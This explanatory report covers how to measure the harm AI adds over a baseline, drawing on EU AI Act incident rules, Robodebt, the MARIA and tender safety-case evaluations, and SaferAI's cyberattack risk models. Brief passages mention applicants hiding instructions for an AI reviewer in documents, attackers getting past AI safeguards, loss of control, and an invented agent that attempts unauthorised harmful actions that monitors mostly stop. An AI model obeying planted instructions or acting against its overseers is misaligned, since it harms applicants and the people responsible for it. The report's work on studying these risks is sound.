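Legislators who require companies to report incidents have to decide how strong the link between the AI and the harm must be. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

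The word "indirectly" makes it harder for companies to exclude incidents involving systems that only give advice. Draft guidance published by the European Commission in September 2025 gives the example of a system that misreads a medical scan. A doctor relies on the result, makes a wrong diagnosis and harms the patient. The incident still counts, even though the doctor's decision came between the system's error and the injury. The same reasoning would cover a reviewer who accepts a mistaken recommendation to refuse a claim.

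The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident once the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, the provider has at most ten days from learning of it. Few investigators could work out in ten days what would have happened without the AI. A low threshold makes sense for a warning system, because the authorities can investigate afterwards and a missed defect may harm more people. But the reports will include cases in which the AI turns out to have made no difference, so their number does not measure how much harm AI has caused.

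The Act's definition of AI also limits the data. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, which probably describes Robodebt. A similar scheme today could harm hundreds of thousands of people and produce no serious incidents under the Act, though it might produce many if it used a machine-learning model.

### Why outcome data are scarce

Much of the harm is hard to see. Li and colleagues observe that an investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence or independent judgement may leave no comparable trace. Hoffmann excludes harms that don't occur as separate events, such as damage to education from overreliance on AI.

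Even when harm is recorded, the records of the harm and of the AI's use are often held by different organizations. A hospital knows that a patient died but not which software the insurer used, and a chatbot company has the conversations but not the death certificates. Linking these records would require access to some of people's most private information. Researchers could measure injuries in the Colorado child-protection trial only because they could link the agency's cases to hospital records.

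Organisations also have reasons not to look for harm. The managers of Robodebt measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and counting false debts would have reduced both. Hoffmann recommends a mandatory reporting system that would collect details of the AI involved in each incident. This would reduce the dependence on journalists, but incident reports alone do not give a rate of harm. Federal rules require reports of driverless car crashes but not of the miles driven, so a crash rate cannot be calculated from those reports. Where there are no records, analysts have to rely on estimates.

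The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, that an official body audit those decisions, and that departments document the assumptions behind their savings forecasts. These measures would help outsiders find faults like the averaging rule. To measure how much harm an AI component causes, an institution would also need to keep:

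- the number of cases the system handled, including those that ended well, by month and software version
- the dates of other changes, such as new deadlines, staff cuts or reporting rules
- the system's recommendation and the final decision in each case, with the reviewer's own judgement recorded first in a random sample
- the true outcome in a random sample of cases, whether or not anyone complained
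- the same information for a period before the system arrived

A random sample need not be large. In 2017 the Ombudsman suggested that the department test a sizeable sample of its online debts and include people who had never replied. The department had sent such debts to 126,571 people in 2016. If it had picked 1,000 of them at random, obtained their real pay records and found 20% of the debts to be wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would have been about 17.5% to 22.5%. The interim process applied the same rules without automation. A second sample of 1,000 debts from that process would have allowed the department to estimate the difference in error rates to within about 3.5 percentage points, and to attribute it to automation if the two sets of cases were otherwise alike.

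## Estimates made without outcome data

Checking a random sample of decisions works only if somebody can find out which of them were right. When nobody can, or when the harm has not happened yet, researchers have two main ways to estimate what AI adds. They can compare what an AI system produces with what people produce, or model how the harm would come about and calculate it with and without AI. Either method gives a figure for marginal risk, but the figure depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions because they have not observed any harm.

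### Four reasons why the right answer may be missing

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, distinguish four reasons why evaluators may have no correct answers to check a system against:

- The answer is unknowable. The selective-labels problem in bail decisions is an example.
- The answer is delayed. A supplier may look sound when it wins a contract, and its fraud may come to light only years later.
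- The answer is expensive. Three experts who each spent five hours on a research paper could judge it reliably, but no journal could afford this for every submission.
- The answer is withheld. An organisation could track how accurate and fair its reviewers are, but it may prefer not to know or not to tell.

Only the first reason makes the answer permanently unavailable. If the answer is expensive to obtain, an evaluator can pay for it on a small sample. If it is delayed, the evaluator can wait or use old cases. A regulator can sometimes order an organisation to release an answer it has withheld.

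Chen and colleagues propose estimating only the marginal risk, which is the new system's risk minus the baseline's, without using correct answers. Risk covers nine items, including safety, fairness, privacy and cost, so the result is a list of differences. Subtraction alone doesn't remove the need for correct answers, because the difference between two unknown error rates is usually unknown too. MARIA avoids this problem by replacing risk with measures that a computer can calculate from the two systems' outputs. Some measure predictability, such as whether a system gives the same score when an application is resubmitted or reworded. Others measure capability, such as speed or agreement with human reviewers. A third group comes from games in which two systems try to persuade each other or predict each other's moves. One system ranks above another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure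 and better on at least one.

MARIA assumes that the existing human process has a tolerable level of risk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people usually accept such a process because it has caused no major failure or they have no better alternative. French tram regulators, by contrast, require a reference system to have a favourable safety record. MARIA also assumes that the AI brings no new kind of risk that would overwhelm existing safeguards, but an organisation would normally want an evaluation to test this.

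Chen and colleagues tried the method on an organisation that assesses written applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a formula combines each person's scores into a weighted total. If the two totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point, a third person reviews the application. The organisation wanted to know whether an AI system could replace one of the first two reviewers.

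The AI and the humans each scored consistently when they repeated the task, but at different levels. Agreement between a human and the AI was moderate, and generally lower than between two humans. The AI changed how often the third reviewer was needed, and it may have slightly favoured large suppliers. It also created a new weakness, because an applicant could hide instructions for the AI in a document. Chen and colleagues give no numbers for these results, so a reader cannot judge how large the differences were.

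### Two hundred synthetic tenders

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give figures for a similar system in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Several of them also worked on MARIA. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Their example is a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people who assess tenders, the bids companies submit for public contracts. The team chose not to train the model on past tenders because it might then have agreed with human reviewers by copying their earlier decisions.

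Lee and colleagues prepared 200 synthetic tenders and had them scored by pairs of humans and by a human paired with the AI. Inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8% for the human and the AI, so the marginal risk was −0.2 percentage points. They conclude that the AI-based process "can be safely adopted" alongside the human one or as a partial replacement for it, and they recommend continued monitoring.

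The difference between 3% and 2.8% is very small for a test of 200 tenders. The percentages must be averages of some kind, since 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, not a whole number, but the case study gives no formula for inconsistency. If each pair made about one independent judgement per tender, a 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly 3.5 points lower with the AI to 3.1 points higher, and the upper end would double the inconsistency. The true interval could be narrower, because both pairs scored the same tenders and may have made several judgements on each.

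Lee and colleagues also set an acceptance threshold of 5%, which they define as a limit on the difference between the two processes but compare with the 2.8% level. An AI that produced 4.9% inconsistency would pass this test, although it would have raised inconsistency by nearly two thirds. Comparing the threshold with the difference would be even more lenient, because inconsistency could then rise from 3% to almost 8%.

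The Swedish breast-screening trial also used a margin, but how strict a margin is depends on the number chosen. If the government would tolerate a rise of at most 1 percentage point, and the true rates were both 3%, each pair would have to score about 3,600 tenders to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger rise. This assumes a one-sided 5% test and one independent judgement per tender.

Lee and colleagues had found similar weaknesses in a review of 112 studies related to safety cases. Comparative claims often lacked a numerical threshold or any account of how well anyone had checked the baseline. Their own example has a threshold, but they offer no separate argument that the human process makes good decisions, reasoning that government policy already accepts that process.

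### A reviewer that always answers 3

The more basic problem is that reviewers can agree without reviewing well. Suppose an AI replaces one of two human reviewers and gives every application 3 out of 5 without reading it. Of 1,000 applications, the remaining human scores 960 between 2 and 4, so the two scores differ by more than a point on only 40. If two humans would have differed by that much on 50, then by this measure the AI has reduced inconsistency from 5% to 4%.

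The same AI would score perfectly on predictability, because repeating or rewording the question would not change its answer. If the organisation averaged the AI's scores with the human's, the human alone would determine the order of the applications, although the organisation would believe that it had two reviewers.

This matters most when the human makes a mistake. Suppose an application deserves 2.2 and a tired reviewer gives it 3.8. A competent second reviewer who gives it 2.2 creates a gap of 1.6 points, so a third person looks at the case. If the AI is the second reviewer and gives it 3, the gap is only 0.8, and no third person looks at the case.

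The measure can also penalise an AI for being useful. If an AI reads every appendix and notices missing documents that humans overlook in 30 of 1,000 applications, it may disagree with its human partner more often. The measure would count these extra disagreements as added risk, although they are the reason for having a second reviewer.

The table shows the problem for simple pass-or-fail decisions. In each row, the partner is a human who decides wrongly in 10% of cases.

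| Second reviewer | Second reviewer's error rate | Disagreement with the human |
|---|---|---|
| A human who makes independent mistakes | 10% | 18% |
| A better AI that makes independent mistakes | 2% | 11.6% |
| An AI that makes the same mistakes as the human | 10% | 0% |

The least useful reviewer has the best disagreement figure. An organisation that chose between the two AI systems by disagreement alone would pick the one that makes five times as many errors.

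Low disagreement limits how much higher the AI's error rate can be than the human's because, as with the judge and the score in Dane County, only disagreements can make one error rate higher than the other. If the AI and the human reviewer reached different pass-or-fail decisions in 2.8% of cases, the AI's error rate could be at most 2.8 percentage points higher. This limit is useful if the human is known to be accurate. It does not apply if scores that differ by up to a point count as agreement, because one score may lead to a contract and the other to a rejection.

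Like the Swedish trial, the tender pilot removed a human as well as adding an AI, so it lacks a comparison with one human working alone. That procedure would have an inconsistency of 0%, because there would be no second reviewer to disagree with. Judged by inconsistency alone, it would be safer than either of the procedures that Lee and colleagues compared.

The 0.2-point difference adds very little to the case for adopting GPT-4o, but this doesn't show that it was a poor reviewer. Lee and colleagues also measured fairness and the quality of the reasons given for each score, and an AI that always answered 3 would have had no reasons to give.

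The synthetic tenders made a better test possible. Someone had to write them anyway, so the researchers could have planted known faults, such as a missing certificate or prices that did not add up, and counted how many each pair of reviewers found. That would have provided correct answers for part of the task with little extra work.

For real applications, Chen and colleagues advise saving scarce expert checks for critical or high-risk cases in which the human and the AI disagree. This is an efficient way to learn which of them was right, but it misses mistakes they both made. To find those, an organisation would also have to check a random sample of the cases in which they agreed.

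### From attackers to damage

Comparing outputs is of little use for crimes, because the harm depends on how many people attempt them and what happens afterwards. SaferAI, a research organisation, models the whole sequence instead. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. These range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to the most capable states, which steal secrets. Each risk model multiplies four factors:

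expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. They define the steps with the help of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. An attacker has to succeed at every step in the risk model, and the probability for each step assumes success at the one before. If three steps have chances of 50%, 40% and 10%, the attack has a 2% chance of success (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1).

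The researchers first estimate all the factors for a pre-AI baseline, in which attackers get no significant help from AI. They use crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies, many of them a few years old, and a specialist reviews each set of figures.

Experts estimate the same factors with AI by reasoning from two *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. For a given task, the experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve that task and every easier one. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times and multiplies them, which produces a range for the total damage.

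An invented example shows how the factors combine.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 24% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 24% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 53% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Expected annual damage | $1 million | $2.16 million | 2.16 | 100% |

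Without AI, 1,000 attempts lead to 20 successes. With AI, 1,440 attempts lead to about 43. The last column uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405 and that of 2.16 is 0.770, so the chance of success accounts for 0.405 / 0.770, or 53%, of the increase. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Murray and colleagues divide the increase this way, which is the Shapley value applied to logarithms. The order of the changes doesn't matter here, because each factor multiplies the total by the same amount whether it changes first or last.

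The shares still don't show what a defender would gain by reversing one change. Keeping the chance of success at 2% would reduce the damage with AI from $2.16 million to $1.44 million. That saves $720,000, or 62% of the $1.16 million increase. Keeping either the number of attackers at 100 or the attempts at 10 would save $360,000, or 31%. As in the claims office, the separate savings add up to more than the increase.

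### How an error in the baseline changes the answer

The ratio of 2.16 depends as much on the estimate without AI as on the estimate with it. Suppose the true chance of success without AI was 3%, because the crime statistics missed some successful attacks. The baseline damage is then $1.5 million, and the ratio falls to 1.44, even though the estimate for attacks with AI is still $2.16 million. The table gives the result for several true values of the chance without AI, with the estimate for attacks with AI held fixed.

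| True chance of success without AI | Baseline damage | Ratio | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | 4.32 | $1.66 million |
| 2% | $1 million | 2.16 | $1.16 million |
| 3% | $1.5 million | 1.44 | $0.66 million |
| 4% | $2 million | 1.08 | $0.16 million |
| 5% | $2.5 million | 0.86 | −$0.34 million |

The true baseline affects both the size of the increase and its explanation. If the baseline is 2%, AI mainly makes attacks more likely to succeed. If it is 3%, AI does not raise the chance of success, and the whole increase comes from additional attackers and attempts. A security team might respond to the first finding by strengthening its network and to the second by preparing for more attacks.

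Large errors are easy to make when researchers calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of many steps. If an attack has seven steps and they underestimate each probability by a tenth of its true value, the product is 48% of the true figure (0.9⁷). Failed attacks leave particularly few public records, so researchers often have no direct figure to check the product against.

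An error in the baseline can also carry over into the estimate with AI, because the experts see the baseline before they answer. If they think in proportions and raise any baseline by half, they would raise a true baseline of 3% to 4.5% with AI. The ratio stays at 2.16, but the marginal risk rises to $1.74 million. Whether the ratio or the dollar figure is more reliable therefore depends on how the experts reason, and readers can't tell that from the final numbers.

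The risk models also change little besides the presence of AI. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, whatever safeguards its developer has added, and that defenders do not respond. In the two-by-two table, the researchers fill in both cells of the top row, which real data seldom allow, but they use estimates. They leave out the bottom row, in which defences also change. If defenders in the example used AI to keep the chance of success at 2%, the damage with AI would be $1.44 million and the ratio would again be 1.44.

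Murray and colleagues leave out the defenders' response because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, but they accept that later versions should include it. They also suggest multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker can get past the AI's safeguards, but leave this factor out for now because determined attackers often get past them.

### Higher risk in seven scenarios, lower in two

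With the AI systems of the time, estimated damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. Estimated damage was lower in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently got more help from AI, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

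"The systems of the time" were those of October 2025. For Cybench, the researchers assumed an AI as capable as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the tasks. For BountyBench, they assumed one as capable as an OpenAI coding system that solved 12.5%. AI systems have improved considerably since then, so the results no longer describe current risk. The researchers also modelled an AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks, and estimated even greater damage.

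The human experts studied only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each made about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and revised them. This process was too slow to repeat for all nine scenarios, so for the overall results the researchers used *simulated experts*. They instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five invented security specialists, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

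For the scenario that both groups studied, the humans estimated a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, by as much as 70%. Because these factors are multiplied together, two that are each 70% lower make the total 91% lower (1 − 0.3 × 0.3).

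It is unclear which group was closer to the truth. A minority of very high estimates raised the human experts' average, and one human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. The simulated experts agreed more closely, but all five came from the same language model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. They also sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI than from a less capable one.

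The researchers found that the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest reason for a change in damage. But the estimates behind this finding came from simulated experts, who had given lower figures than humans for similar quantities. AI may therefore increase the number of attacks more than the results suggest.

The result for fraudulent emails has a separate weakness because neither benchmark tests whether an AI can deceive people, the main skill the crime requires. The simulated experts had to guess how persuasive an AI would be from its ability to solve hacking puzzles and exploit software flaws. AI performs well in persuasion experiments, so a large increase is plausible, but the benchmark scores provide little support for the estimate.

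### How a narrower range can look like lower risk

Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the lower damage in the two exceptional scenarios. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time could slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. This effect might be real, though the simulated experts thought the most capable states could limit it.

The other reason is that the simulated experts often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range when they estimated a factor with AI than without it, even though they had seen the baseline range. Many baseline estimates were skewed, with a small chance of a value far from the most likely one. Reducing that skew can lower the average even when the best guess stays the same or rises.

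For quantities such as damage, the researchers use a formula that calculates the average from the lowest value, the most likely value and the highest value:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In an invented example, one attack without AI most likely causes $1 million in damage, but could cause anything from $0.2 million to $19.8 million. The average is (0.2 + 4 + 19.8) / 6 = $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million, with a range from $0.6 million to $1.8 million. The average is now (0.6 + 4.8 + 1.8) / 6 = $1.2 million. The estimated damage from a typical attack rises by 20%, but the average falls by 70% because the new range excludes the rare, very expensive attacks.

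In several other scenarios, Murray and colleagues found signs of the same effect in individual factors, but increases in the other factors outweighed it. Some of the seven increases may therefore be too small. The researchers could reduce the problem by asking each expert how much AI would multiply the baseline value and applying the answer to the whole baseline range. In the example, a multiplier of 1.2 would raise the average from $4 million to $4.8 million.

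### Three false estimates

Because so much depends on the baseline, Murray and colleagues tested whether a specialist would notice a mistake in it. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, each with a written justification. They had falsified three of the estimates and their justifications. The expert objected to all three.

The test is sensible, and the organisation in the tender example could use something similar, but it involved only one reviewer and three errors. A reviewer who notices only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about one time in twenty. A larger test should also count objections to the genuine estimates, because a reviewer who disputes every figure would catch all the false ones but be as uninformative as the AI that always answers 3.

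Catching a planted error also doesn't prove that the other estimates are right. If everyone in the field relies on the same outdated statistic, the researchers may put it into the baseline and the reviewer may approve it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who see a finished set of figures may stay too close to them. They suggest having several experts build the baseline separately and then settle their differences, which would cost more.

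### Harm that cannot happen without AI

Some risks have no baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues mention this briefly for *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. A person could attempt a cyberattack without AI, but a loss-of-control event cannot happen without AI because the AI is itself the attacker.

The expected harm without AI is then zero by definition, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk. Neither a ratio such as 2.16 nor the logarithmic shares can be calculated, because both would require dividing by zero. Experts usually start from a known rate of crime and estimate how much AI adds to it, but here they must estimate the whole risk directly.

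A similar difficulty arises when AI makes a new kind of crime possible. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no unskilled hackers attempt this today, the baseline is zero, and the researchers would have to choose a number of future attackers without a current figure to scale up.

Even when a harm could not happen without AI, the procedure around the AI can affect how much harm occurs. In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. In 10 of every 100,000 tasks, the agent attempts something harmful that nobody authorised, and human monitors stop 9 of the 10. The table shows the harms per 100,000 tasks.

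| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors in place | 0 | 1 |
| Monitors removed | 0 | 10 |

Removing the monitors adds 9 harms when the AI is in use and none when it isn't, so all 9 are an interaction between the two. The AI was necessary for all 10 harms, but keeping the monitors would have prevented 9. A company that attributed all 10 to the AI could overlook its own decision to stop monitoring it. For this kind of risk, the more informative baseline is often the same AI with different permissions or more supervision.

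Whether a baseline exists also depends on how broadly researchers define the harm. Deletion of a company's records by an AI agent requires an agent, but unauthorized deletion in general does not, since employees also delete records without permission. If the agent replaced some of those employees, how often they did this is a possible baseline. No such comparison is available for a loss of control on a scale that no group of people could cause.

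### The case for publishing uncertain numbers

SaferAI estimated the risks in numbers rather than describing them in words, despite these weaknesses. Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Two specialists may both say that AI makes ransomware "significantly" worse when one expects 20% more damage and the other expects ten times as much. If they fill in the same risk model, they may find that they disagree only about the number of attackers, and can then look for evidence on that.

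Numerical estimates are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent annual figures show no effect, somebody should re-examine the model. Those figures could not clearly contradict a prediction of "significant" harm. Numerical estimates can also be compared with a limit, such as the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

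The check against annual figures works better for large effects than small ones. If the damage from a type of attack often doubles or halves from year to year, a tenfold rise would probably stand out, but the invented ratio of 2.16 might not. Murray and colleagues add that AI and the pattern of crime are changing at the same time, so even a visible rise would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability. They therefore hope to record predictions of uplift trial results before the trials begin.

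People may also repeat a published figure without its warnings. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but believe the results can help show the direction of effects and set priorities. Even these uses require care, since in two of the nine scenarios the direction may have depended partly on how wide the simulated experts' ranges were. The list of factors is more dependable than the estimates, because a defender can use it to decide which facts to collect first.

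The laboratory trial with novices shows that a numerical forecast can be useful even when it is wrong. The forecasters gave percentages beforehand, so anyone could compare them with the results and see that they had overestimated success in both groups, and by much more in the group with AI.
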